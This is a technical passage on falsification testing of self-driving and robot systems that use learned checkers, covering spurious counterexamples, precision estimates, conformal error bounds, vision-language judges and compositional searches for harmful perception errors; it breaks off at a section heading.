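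In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle of several drawers, using a model called Robometer to score camera images of each attempt. Its average accuracy hid a harmful weakness. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time, but only 54 percent of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a physical robot, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for those trained on the simulator's record.

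The increase was predictable. Under gentle optimization, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is better than that of the runs it can replace. In each study, Luo and colleagues labeled between 120 and 512 runs of the untrained policy and compared these averages. The comparison gave the right answer in all nine studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training.

A falsification team could adapt this check by taking a random sample of runs and grouping the safe ones by type, such as painted figures, reflections and shadows. Any group with a lower average score than the sample as a whole is likely to become more common during the search. If the search optimizes strongly, the lowest scores in each group matter more than the group's average.

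Seyam and colleagues report more reassuring results in driving. They used their surrogates to search for scenes in which another vehicle would cause a collision, then rendered 50 scenes for each planner and ran the planner itself on them. SparseDrive collided with the attacking vehicle in 32 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26. These shares, 64 and 52 percent, are close to the surrogates' precision on ordinary recordings, which was 60 and 67 percent. With only 50 scenes per planner, each share is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and the rendered scenes differ from the recordings in other ways. The search also used unusually good surrogates, which contained the planners' own planning components, and penalized physically unrealistic attacks.

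### False reports that reveal a defect

A spurious counterexample may still lead to a useful repair. If the car's own network also mistakes the painted figure for a pedestrian, the car may brake hard on an empty road and be hit from behind. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites reports that phantom braking in Tesla's camera-based driver assistance contributed to several incidents.

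This is a good reason to keep false reports, but not to count them as collisions. The tester can run the recorded images through the car's perception to see whether the car makes the same error. If only the checker's network makes it, the defect is in the test equipment. If the car brakes for the paint, it violates a different requirement, such as not braking hard when the lane is clear, which a true-state checker can test directly.

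The number of false reports a team can accept depends on the harm each one does. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI for physical machines, cites a study by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues of monitors that interrupt a robot when they predict failure. Even with a perfect and instant failure detector, unnecessary resets would outweigh the benefit if false alarms exceeded 2 to 3 percent. In falsification, the harm is mostly lost review time. At a precision of 8.7 percent and ten minutes per report, finding one real hazard takes nearly two hours of review.

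### Measuring precision by score band

The predicate's error distribution under search is rarely known in advance, so the tester should label a sample of the violations the search reports. The sample should cover several bands of scores, because one overall precision figure would not show the difference between the two constructed examples. *No Free Checker* recommends comparing scores with observed outcomes in each band and giving the number of labels used to compute each error rate.

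The tester chooses the bands before seeing any labels and draws reports at random within each, because picking the most striking ones would bias the result. The labels come from the true-state score where there is one, and otherwise from people, preferably ones who have not seen the scores. At least two people should judge each run, because their judgments can differ widely. In the human check of *AutoMT*'s reports, agreement between the judges was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unclear runs should stay in the sample under their own label, given how the close pairs affected the drawer scorer. Reports caused by simulator artifacts count as false, and so do reports of collisions that no car could have avoided. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) consider such collisions a common product of tests built around critical situations.

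If k of n labeled reports in a band are real, the estimated precision is p = k/n. The Wilson interval, which remains usable when p is near 0 or 1, has the limits

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. In a constructed example, a search produces 2,000 reports and the tester labels 50 from each band:

| Score band | Reports | Labeled | Real | Precision | 95% interval |
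|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to −1 | 200 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 67–89% |
| −1 to −3 | 300 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 28–54% |
| Below −3 | 1,500 | 50 | 1 | 2% | 0.4–10% |

Here precision falls as the score gets lower, which suggests rare large errors, so the team should review the mildest violations first. Weighting each band by its size gives an estimated 160 + 120 + 30 = 310 real hazards among all 2,000 reports, a precision of 15.5 percent. Pooling the labels without weighting would give 61 of 150, or 41 percent. Even a band with no real hazards among 50 labels could have a precision of up to 7 percent, so the tester should not discard it on that basis alone.

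The intervals assume independent reports, but a guided search often returns many variations of one scene. Fifty reports of the same painted figure are closer to one observation than to fifty. The tester can group near-identical scenarios and sample one from each group, which gives the precision per distinct scenario. The estimate also applies only to the search that produced the reports. A larger budget, a different optimizer or a retrained predicate can shift the reports toward other errors, so each of these changes requires a new sample. Labeling reports measures only false alarms, and finding missed hazards requires a separate sample of the runs that passed.

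## Writing a learned predicate that carries its own uncertainty

A learned checker's error rate depends partly on how its author turns the network's output into a predicate. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) gives the usual definition, in which a predicate is true when a function h of the signals is zero or more. The value of h can then serve as the margin. Signal temporal logic (STL) accepts almost any function as h, so the predicate "no pedestrian is in the car's path" can have very different margins depending on which h the author chooses.

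| Network output | Possible margin | What the margin measures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.7 minus the highest pedestrian confidence in the path | How sure the network is |
| Thresholded confidence | +1 if that confidence is below 0.7, otherwise −1 | Nothing beyond the verdict |
| Embedding distance | Distance from the camera image to reference images of a blocked path, minus a threshold | How different the scene looks |
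| Answer from a vision-language model | +1 for "clear", −1 for "blocked", or a probability | The model's judgment |

None of these margins is in meters.

### Confidence and physical margin

A detector gives each object a confidence between 0 and 1. Subtracting a threshold from this confidence produces a signed number, as robustness requires, but the size of that number does not measure how close the car came to harm. A detector may give 0.99 to a pedestrian 50 meters away in sunshine and 0.6 to one 5 meters away in fog.

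Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, list a detector's output for six consecutive street images. The first two images are 0.04 seconds apart, and about 91 percent of the second image's box around a cyclist lies inside the first image's box. The detector's confidence still falls from 0.75 to 0.57. With a threshold of 0.7, the margin drops from +0.05 to −0.13 although the street has barely changed.

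The minimum operators then compare this margin with physical margins. Suppose the car must always detect a pedestrian with at least 0.7 confidence and stay at least 2 meters away. In run C, the confidence falls to 0.75 and the distance to 2.4 meters. In run D, the confidence stays at 0.95 or more, but the car comes within 2.1 meters. The table also gives the confidence margin in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), another common scale for the same output.

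| | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|
| Distance margin (m) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Confidence margin | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Robustness | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Confidence margin in log odds | 0.25 | 2.10 |
| Robustness using log odds | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Both scales give the same verdicts, but a guided search would continue from run C on the first scale and from run D on the second. On the first scale, the confidence margin cannot exceed 0.3, so until the car is within 2.3 meters of the pedestrian, the search can lower the score only by making the pedestrian harder to recognize, for instance by dimming the light.

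Calibrating the confidence does not solve this. When a calibrated detector gives a confidence of 0.99, it is right 99 percent of the time. If it gives 0.99 in each of 200 frames and the errors are independent, the minimum is 0.99, but the chance that all 200 detections are right is only 13 percent. A safer design computes the margin from an estimate in physical units and uses the uncertainty of that estimate to decide whether the checker should give a verdict.

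### Consistency requirements for detectors

Signal temporal logic works with a fixed list of signals, whereas a detector returns a different number of objects in each frame. Timed quality temporal logic therefore adds the quantifiers "for every object" and "there is an object". Its formulas can refer to an object's identity number, class and confidence, and can compare an object with itself in a later frame. CPS-VO's *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, a project page, gives an example in words, which amounts to this formula:

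For every frame x and every object a in x: if class(a, x) = cyclist and confidence(a, x) > 0.7, then for every frame y from x + 1 to x + 5, class(a, y) = cyclist and confidence(a, y) > 0.6.

The detector's output for the cyclist in the six street images violates the formula in the second frame, where the confidence is 0.57. In the third frame, the detector classifies the cyclist as a pedestrian. Finding this did not require labeling the images.

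Spatio-temporal perception logic adds regions of the image or of three-dimensional space, so a formula can also refer to overlaps, areas and distances. Hekmatnejad and colleagues use it to require that a newly detected object must not vanish in the next two frames:

G ∀a@x ( new(a) → G ( (τ − x ≤ 1 and F − x ≤ 2) → ∃b (b = a) ) )

Here a@x selects an object and stores the moment of selection, τ − x is the number of seconds since then, and F − x is the number of frames. new(a) means that no object in the previous frame had the same identity number. A spatial requirement from Balakrishnan and colleagues catches objects that jump across the image. It requires at least 30 percent of an object's box to overlap with its box in the previous frame. Both logics normally return true or false, so a guided falsifier needs an additional score, such as the overlap minus 0.3.

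These formulas depend on correct identity numbers. In the six street images, the formula for vanishing objects flags pedestrian 4 as missing from the second frame, but the coordinates show that this pedestrian is still there and has been renumbered 3. The detection that actually vanished was a second box on top of the cyclist. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest matching objects of the same class whose boxes intersect when identity numbers are unreliable. Objects that leave the camera's view can also cause false alarms, so Balakrishnan and colleagues exclude objects near the edges of the image.

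Consistency checks can reveal serious faults. Hekmatnejad and colleagues cite the 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, where the sensors had detected the pedestrian but the perception system kept changing the object's class and could not predict its path. However, the checks miss errors that are consistent. If the detector classifies the painted figure as a pedestrian in every frame, it satisfies all three requirements. If it never detects the pedestrian in dark clothes, the formula is true because "for every object" has no object to apply to. Finding either error requires ground truth, which a tester can add to the formula as a second list of objects. That list also needs checking because Hekmatnejad and colleagues found inconsistent labels in KITTI, the public driving dataset from which the six images come.

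### Similarity to a reference image

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines predicates on image embeddings instead of lists of objects. An encoder converts each camera image into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar scenes have embeddings that are close together. The user supplies reference images of a concept, such as a robot gripper that has not grasped an object. The predicate is true if the distance from the current embedding to the nearest reference embedding is at most a threshold ε, and its margin is ε minus that distance.

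In one example, ε is 0.409 and the distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Subtracting each distance from ε gives margins of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and about −0.02, so "always not grasped" fails in the last frame, where the gripper is holding the object. Adding a concept requires only new reference images, not a new detector. But like a confidence score, the margin is not a physical quantity, and the method works only if the encoder separates the concept from everything else that changes in the image.

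Kapoor and colleagues set ε in two ways. One maximizes the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, on labeled frames. The other uses conformal prediction, a method for deriving guarantees from labeled examples. They find the largest distance in each calibration run among the frames where the concept was truly present, then choose ε to cover this maximum in at least 90 percent of new runs.

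This second threshold limits only missed occurrences of the concept. A safety team should therefore write the predicate for the dangerous condition, such as "a pedestrian is close ahead", so that the threshold limits missed hazards. If the predicate is "the path is clear", the threshold limits false alarms instead and can hide hazards, because a looser threshold counts more scenes as clear.

| Concept | Precision / detection rate, F1 threshold | Precision / detection rate, conformal threshold |
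|---|---|---|
| Simulated car at its goal | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.79 / 0.93 |
| Simulated car near an obstacle | 0.69 / 0.94 | 0.70 / 0.92 |
| Simulated arm grasping an object | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.88 |

The obstacle predicate agreed with the true state in 96.5 percent of frames. But frames near the obstacle were rare, so about three in ten of the frames it classified as near the obstacle were actually not. In the grasping task, the conformal threshold lowered the detection rate because conformal prediction is designed to meet a minimum rate, not exceed it.

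On three simulated manipulation tasks, the method had an average F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.79 and 0.75 for two other embedding methods. It scored only 0.59 on the hardest task, sorting blocks. On five recordings of real robots, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.39 for Qwen2-VL, a small vision-language model. None of the tests involved traffic.

Some falsifiers also use similarity scores. Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, search for car interiors that a model describes wrongly. They compare the model's caption with a template filled in from the simulator's settings, and count a failure only if four text-similarity scores are all low. A correct caption about the luggage might still be counted as a failure if the template mentions only the driver. In a second mode, the model answers multiple-choice questions,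 such as one about the driver's expression, and the checker compares each answer with the simulator's setting. That comparison needs no learned score, so closed questions are preferable wherever the simulator stores the answer.

### Error bounds and a third verdict

Conformal prediction can also put a bound on the error of a robustness score, without assuming that the errors follow any particular distribution. The tester needs n calibration runs that have both a learned score and a true-state score. For each run, the tester computes the absolute difference between the two, then sorts the differences from smallest to largest. The bound q is the k-th smallest, where

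k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the error rate that the tester accepts. If the calibration runs and a new run are exchangeable, the learned score of the new run is within q of its true score with a probability of at least 1 − α. For a learned score s, the checker then has three verdicts:

- Violated, if s + q is below zero.
- Satisfied, if s − q is zero or more.
- Undecided, in all other cases.

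Suppose a tester has 19 calibration runs for the requirement that the distance is always at least 2 meters. In 17 of them, the scores differ by 0.8 meters or less. In the other two, they differ by 0.9 meters and 12 meters. The 12-meter difference occurred because the network missed a pedestrian. With α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest difference, which is 0.9 meters.

| New run | Learned score | Range for the true score | Verdict | True score |
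|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stops 2.5 m from an obstacle | −0.4 | −1.3 to +0.5 | Undecided | +0.5 |
| Car brakes too late | −1.6 | −2.5 to −0.7 | Violated | −1.2 |
| Car stops early | +2.0 | +1.1 to +2.9 | Satisfied | +2.3 |
| Car hits a pedestrian in dark clothes | +48 | +47.1 to +48.9 | Satisfied | −2 or lower |

The first run was a spurious counterexample when the checker had only two verdicts. The last run is still a missed hazard, because the guarantee allows one run in ten to exceed the bound by any amount. With α = 0.05, k is 19 and q is 12 meters, so the first three runs become undecided and the checker still passes the fourth. With α = 0.01, k is 20, which is more than the 19 calibration runs, so there is no bound. An error rate of 1 percent requires at least 99 calibration runs.

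The guarantee is also an average over all runs. If hazards occur in 0.1 percent of runs, a bound that fails in 10 percent of runs could fail in every hazardous one. Calibrating only on hazardous runs fixes this, but for α = 0.1 requires at least nine such runs with known true scores.

A tester who wants one bound for several formulas can calibrate on the largest distance error in any frame of each run. The bound holds for every formula built from that distance, because minimums, maximums and sign changes cannot enlarge an error. For formulas learned from data, *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) calibrates on the robustness values themselves when the calibration runs have no true score.

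### Calibration under an adaptive search

Runs are exchangeable if every order of the calibration runs and the new run is equally likely. Independent random draws from one set of scenarios meet this condition. A guided falsifier breaks it by choosing each scenario based on earlier scores, which favors runs with large errors. A bound of 0.9 meters from 19 runs without painted figures does not apply if the search then finds hundreds of painted figures.

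Changed conditions can invalidate a calibration even without a search. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) note in *FailBench* that monitors that read a robot policy's internal states become less accurate with clutter, new lighting or unfamiliar objects, and they call calibration under such shifts an open problem.

One published remedy is adaptive conformal prediction, which *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) combines with robustness scores. In its standard form, the method adjusts the error rate after each observation:

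next α = current α + γ × (target α − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 if it held, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. A failure lowers α, which widens the next bound. The method controls the share of failures over a long sequence, but it requires checking after each run whether the bound held. A falsifier would therefore need the true score for every run, which would make the learned predicate unnecessary. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, also cites a method by Barber and colleagues whose guarantee weakens gradually as the data depart from exchangeability.

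A simpler solution is to calibrate after the search ends, by computing q from a random sample of the reports, using their true scores. The random draw makes the sampled reports exchangeable with the rest, however the search found them. The resulting bound applies to a report picked at random from the remainder, but not to the one with the lowest score, because picking that one selects by score again.

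### Vision-language models as judges

When the simulator has no record of a property and people cannot review every run, a team may ask a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. For driving, the evidence so far is discouraging. Qwen, the hazard monitor described earlier, missed nearly all of the unsafe frames. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026) asked more than 25 models about short sequences of driving images, such as whether the car was accelerating or following another vehicle. The best model answered 57 percent correctly. People reached 65 percent with animated images but only 56 percent with the collages of stills that the models saw. The models recognized static objects well and motion poorly, although motion matters more for most hazards. The models tested included GPT-4o and others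 far behind today's best, and none of the questions was directly about danger.

Robotics has more direct measurements, because many datasets record whether an attempt succeeded. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 0.5. On assembly tasks, where success depends on small parts making contact, no model exceeded 0.60. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so these figures may understate what a judge can now do.

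A checker that tends to count doubtful cases as successes produces few spurious counterexamples but misses many hazards. Navasardyan and colleagues found this bias in the reasoning of one model, Gemma. In one recording, the gripper drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma's reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports a similar bias in another system, whose judge passed 61 of 101 failed runs.

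Changing the prompt can replace one kind of error with the other. In a test that the same survey describes, a judge with a generic instruction passed 26.1 percent of the failed attempts. An instruction optimized on three demonstrations reduced that share to zero, but the judge then recognized only 68.8 percent of the successes. In a falsifier, that error rate would turn nearly a third of the safe runs into spurious counterexamples.

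Specialized judges do well on the kind of data they were trained on. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2 percent on 268 new attempts by the same robot model. On these attempts, the judge had a 0.993 probability of scoring a random success above a random failure. On attempts from other laboratories and robots, that probability was 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 of the model Chen started from. Navasardyan and colleagues were able to compare five specialists with their original models, and all five did worse across the whole benchmark. One of them had a published accuracy of 80.6 percent on data in which about 80 percent of the attempts were failures. On a balanced sample, it labeled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

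Adding judges helps less than their individual error rates suggest. In Navasardyan and colleagues' test, a majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best model alone. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have scored roughly 0.83. Cropping the images to the region that decides the outcome helped about as much as voting, raising the best model's score from 0.773 to 0.797.

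A different source of evidence is likely to help more than another model given the same images. Contact is the hardest thing for these judges to detect, but a physics simulator normally computes it, so the checker can read it directly. A language model can also write the requirement instead of judging the run. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to translate instructions into signal temporal logic with a fixed library of predicates, such as "grasped" and "placed". A separate monitor evaluates these predicates on the positions of the objects. The translation may be wrong, but a person can check one formula more easily than thousands of verdicts.

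For properties that only a judge or a person can assess, the tester can estimate the judge's error rates under search conditions by having people label a random sample of runs. If the judge returns probabilities, the tester can use the same labels to add a third verdict. For each labeled run, the tester takes 1 minus the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer, and calculates q from these values as before. For a new run, the checker keeps every answer whose probability is at least 1 − q. If it keeps only "hazard" or only "safe", that is the verdict. If it keeps both or neither, it returns the third verdict and the run goes to a person.

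## Splitting the search between perfect and always-wrong perception

A falsifier has to find the few perception errors that cause harm among many harmless ones, and it cannot try every image in every driving situation. The compositional method of Dreossi and colleagues shortens the search by first working out, without any images, where a perception error could matter. The tester then looks for misclassified images only there and runs the complete system on them.

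### The region of uncertainty

The tester replaces the network with two substitutes, one that always gives the right answer and one that always gives the wrong answer. Neither needs an image, so the falsifier varies only quantities such as the car's initial speed and its distance from the obstacle. It runs the system with each substitute across the range of these starting conditions and records where the requirement holds. Each starting condition then falls into one of four groups:

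| With perfect perception | With always-wrong perception | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Left out of the search |
| Safe | Unsafe | Searched for misclassified images |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Reported as a violation |
| Unsafe | Safe | Reported as a violation |

The region of uncertainty is the set of conditions that are safe with perfect perception but unsafe with always-wrong perception. It is written S⁺ \ S⁻, where S⁺ is the set of conditions that are safe with perfect perception and S⁻ is the set that are safe with always-wrong perception. A tester can skip the always-wrong runs and search all of S⁺, but then has more images to examine.

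A second program generates images that match this region, passes them to the real network and records which ones the network misclassifies. The falsifier then runs the unmodified system, including the real network, from the corresponding starting conditions. If the car stays safe despite the misclassification, the tester revises the region and repeats the cycle until a violation is found or time runs out.

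The search adds conditions that are unsafe with perfect perception directly to the results, because better perception would not make them safe. There can be many such conditions. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), two planners received ground-truth objects and drove 16-second events in closed loop. PDM-Closed completed 89.7 percent of the events without having an at-fault collision, breaking a rule, leaving the road or stalling. Diffusion Planner did so in only 56.8 percent.

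But the algorithm never runs these conditions on the real system, and a perception error can prevent a collision by luck. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* describes 18,356 simulated crossings of an intersection without traffic lights, about half of them with errors inserted into the car's list of objects. Errors aimed at the third crossing vehicle cut the odds of a collision to about a quarter of normal. A condition that is unsafe only with perfect perception may therefore be a spurious counterexample for the car as built, and one more run with the real network would show whether it is.

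### Generating the images

Dreossi and colleagues scale their three image parameters (sideways position, distance and brightness) to run from 0 to 1. A scene generator turns each triple of values into a picture of a car on a desert highway. The triple (0, 0, 0) gives a dark picture of a nearby car on the left, and (1, 1, 1) gives a bright picture of a distant car on the right. In their braking experiment, the distance value is the distance in meters divided by 200, so a car 40 meters away has the value 0.2.

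Random triples would leave some parts of this space crowded and others empty, so the search uses sequences that spread the points more evenly. Each coordinate in a Halton sequence comes from writing the sample's number in a prime base, reversing the digits and putting them after "0.". In base 2, the samples 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 10, 11 and 100, which become 0.1, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.001, or 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. Each dimension uses a different prime. In a lattice sequence of m samples, the first coordinate of sample i is i/m, and the others are the fractional parts of i multiplied by fixed irrational numbers.

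They used 1,000 lattice points to test two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, both trained on the public photo collection ImageNet. They then interpolated between the results to map where each network fails to recognize the car. On 300 random pictures, the map's prediction differed from AlexNet's actual output 8.7 percent of the time and from Inception-v3's 17.3 percent, so the maps are useful for finding candidates but cannot replace running the network itself.

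AlexNet did worst on cars between the two lanes, perhaps because its training data had few such pictures. Inception-v3 made fewer mistakes. A coarser sample could easily have skipped one of them, a miss surrounded by correct answers.

### The emergency-braking experiment

Both networks are long obsolete, but the experiment is still a clear example of sorting perception errors by their consequences. A simulated car approaches a stationary one from up to 60 meters away, at up to 40 miles per hour. Radar measures the distance within 30 meters. Beyond that, the car depends on the camera and classifier, which can put the braking system into a warning mode. The distance between the cars must always stay above zero.

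The table shows six starting conditions with misclassified pictures. The last column, calculated separately as v²/2d, gives the constant deceleration that would have stopped the car just short of the obstacle if braking had begun at once.

| Speed (mph) | Distance (m) | Robustness | Outcome | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | Collision | 1.56 |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | Collision | 1.62 |
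| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | Collision | 1.71 |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 | Safe | 1.57 |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 | Safe | 1.64 |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 | Safe | 1.39 |

Robustness here is the smallest distance in the run. A value near −24 means the model let the car continue past the obstacle's position, so it is a poor measure of how severe the crash would be.

The three safe runs are benign misclassifications, and they prove that a missed car is not enough to cause a collision. Nor could a tester have picked them out with simple physics. Sorted by the braking needed, the six runs alternate between safe and unsafe. The outcome probably depends on when the controller switches modes, which only a run of the whole system reveals. (Dreossi and colleagues chose these six as examples, so three out of six is not an estimate of how many errors are benign.)

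To show that the collisions depended on the classifier, they moved the obstacle sideways in two of the pictures so that AlexNet would recognize it. The run at 27 mph went from −23.86 to 9.09, and the run at 31 mph from −24.38 to 12.41. The requirement concerns only the distance ahead, and speed, distance and brightness stayed the same, so the classifier's answer is the only plausible reason for the change. Ground-truth replay is a more direct test because it corrects the network's answer without changing the scene.

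Inception-v3's isolated error was in a picture of a car 4.88 meters away. The system does not use the camera at that distance, and the car under test collided from any starting speed between 4 and 40 mph, just as it did with perfect perception. Correcting the error would therefore not have prevented the collision, though a tester who saw the misclassified picture beside the collision might well have blamed the network.

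In a second experiment, a car in another simulator had to brake for cows. Its network was 95 percent accurate on validation images. Dreossi and colleagues skipped the two substitutes and searched directly for misclassified images, varying the cow's sideways position, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture. Most of the misclassified images they simulated led to a collision. The brakes depended on the camera alone, whereas in the first experiment the radar could take over at 30 meters. The share of errors that are harmless therefore depends on the whole car, not just its network.

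### When the two extremes are not enough

The method leaves out every condition in which the car is safe with both perfect and always-wrong perception. This is justified only if the car is also safe in those conditions with any perception in between.

A condition can be safe under both perfect and always-wrong perception but unsafe when perception is only partly wrong. Suppose a car comes up behind a slow truck while another car drives alongside in the next lane. With perfect perception, the planner detects both vehicles and brakes. If the camera misses both, the car stays in its lane and stops when its radar detects the truck. If the camera detects the truck but misses the other car, the planner changes lanes and causes a collision. The method never searches this condition because both extremes are safe, so it misses the collision.

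Errors can also arise between frames. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) replaced the perception of Apollo, an open-source driving system, with a program that inserts chosen errors. In one test, a pedestrian crossed the road and the program reported the pedestrian correctly in every frame, but sometimes treated the detection as a new object. As the chance of this approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, failed to predict the path and did not brake.

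The 2018 Uber crash was similar in that the perception system kept reclassifying the pedestrian. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the car had detected the pedestrian about six seconds before the collision. Neither case shows that unstable perception is worse than none, since a car that never detected the pedestrian would presumably not have braked either. But the image search would miss Apollo's failure even inside the region of uncertainty, because no single frame was wrong.

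Permanent errors do more harm on average than intermittent ones. In the intersection simulations, they multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.86, compared with 2.34 for intermittent errors. But more error did not always mean more danger. A blind region 60 degrees wide multiplied the odds by 5.28, less than the 6.12 for one 50 degrees wide, although the difference could be chance. So the always-wrong substitute is a reasonable guide to where danger is likely, but it does not give an upper limit on the danger.

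"Always wrong" is unclear for an object detector, which can miss any object, invent others or misplace them by any distance, whereas a yes-or-no classifier has only one wrong answer for each image. *EMPERROR* (2024) instead uses a generative model of a detector's errors and searches for plausible ones that push the planned path toward a safety violation. This can find harmful mixtures, such as the missed car beside the truck, if they are plausible under the model.

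The two safe sets also come from a limited number of simulated runs. With AlexNet in place, a car at 25 mph collided from 40 meters but stopped safely from 45, so a widely spaced sample could miss a narrow band of dangerous conditions. If the tester misses such a band in the always-wrong runs, the region of uncertainty will be too small, and no later step will correct it.

Another weak point is the link between images and starting conditions, which Dreossi and colleagues defined by hand. If the car in their picture for 40 meters looks 50 meters away, the method assigns the error to the wrong condition. A simulator that renders images from its own state avoids this problem. The braking experiment also paired each starting condition with a single picture, although a camera's view changes as the car approaches. A car missed at 45 meters may be detected at 38, so the experiment may overstate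 how long such an error lasts. The cow experiment used sequences of images instead.

### How often detector errors become driving failures

The braking experiment showed that benign misclassifications exist. Later work suggests that they are common, largely because driving systems retain earlier detections. A tracker links detections across frames and keeps an object on its list for a while after the detector loses it. In an example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses and five more lead to a crash, so a run of 13 misses is harmless. If the detector missed 30 percent of frames independently, the chance of missing 14 particular frames in a row would be about one in 20 million. Real errors cluster, so the true chance is much higher.

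For the same reason, the length of a gap in detection matters more than the number of misses. When Piazzoni and colleagues had Apollo follow another car, its success rate stopped improving once it detected the car about 75 percent of the time. The length of the longest gap had a much stronger effect on success. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) notes that trackers usually remove flickering errors, which makes uninterrupted misses more severe.

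Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether stop signs altered to fool a detector also make a car fail to stop. They filmed the signs from a range of distances, recorded how often each detector missed them, and removed detections at the same rates in a closed-loop simulation. The most effective alteration hid the sign 71 percent of the time. Even so, the car never crossed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, in ten runs per setting, because the tracker always registered the sign before the car reached its braking distance. For example, the detector still recognized one altered sign in 90 percent of frames at 15 to 20 meters, and braking from 30 mph takes about 15 meters.

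They then redesigned the alterations with the whole system in mind, and the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points. An error that is harmless at an arbitrary moment may therefore be dangerous when an optimizer, such as a falsifier, chooses the moment.

Production cars can remember signs for even longer. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested altered signs on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. One likely reason is that the cars store a detected sign until they have passed it. To hide a sign from such a car, an error has to occur at every opportunity for detection, but a false sign needs only one. With 20 independent opportunities, an error that hides the sign with 90 percent probability at each one keeps it hidden for the whole approach only 12 percent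 of the time. An error that creates a false sign with 10 percent probability at each one does so at least once in 88 percent of approaches. Because the memory makes most misses harmless but prolongs false detections, a tester cannot adjust for both kinds of error in the same way.

Many other errors are harmless because of where they occur. *The missing link* (2021) calls a misperception hazardous or benign depending on context, such as distance. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) builds a similar distinction into a detection score by counting only visible objects that significantly affect motion planning.

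*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) estimates the consequences of errors by three perception systems on two public datasets. For each missed object, it calculates the hardest braking the object would have required, and for each phantom object, the speed the car would have lost by braking for it. Between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. The calculation still overstates the danger of the other errors because it ignores lanes. About 90 percent of the critical missed cars in the nuScenes dataset were outside the test car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose cases to examine, not to replace closed-loop tests.

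Distance alone can mislead too. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) considers a car that needs about 30 meters to stop. Missing an obstacle is worst at 30 meters, where detecting it would just have prevented the collision. At 20 meters the car would crash even if it detected the obstacle, as with the picture at 4.88 meters.

A benign error may still reduce the safety margin. In the intersection simulations, errors with a 1 percent probability did not measurably change the odds of a collision, but they shortened the average closest approach to another vehicle from 8.6 to 7.0 meters. A tester who records the robustness of each run, and not only whether it passed, will notice this.

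A system can also fail when tests of its perception component reveal no problem. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) compared tests of steering networks on fixed images with tests in closed loop. Large errors on fixed images led to safety violations, but the image tests missed many of the violations that occurred in closed loop. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) cites similar findings and attributes them to the difficulty of tracing a failure to individual prediction errors, which may be small. Each steering error moves the car slightly and changes the next image, so errors can add up. A search for clearly misclassified images would miss such failures, so the compositional method is better suited to networks that recognize objects than to networks that steer.

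### From classifiers to detectors

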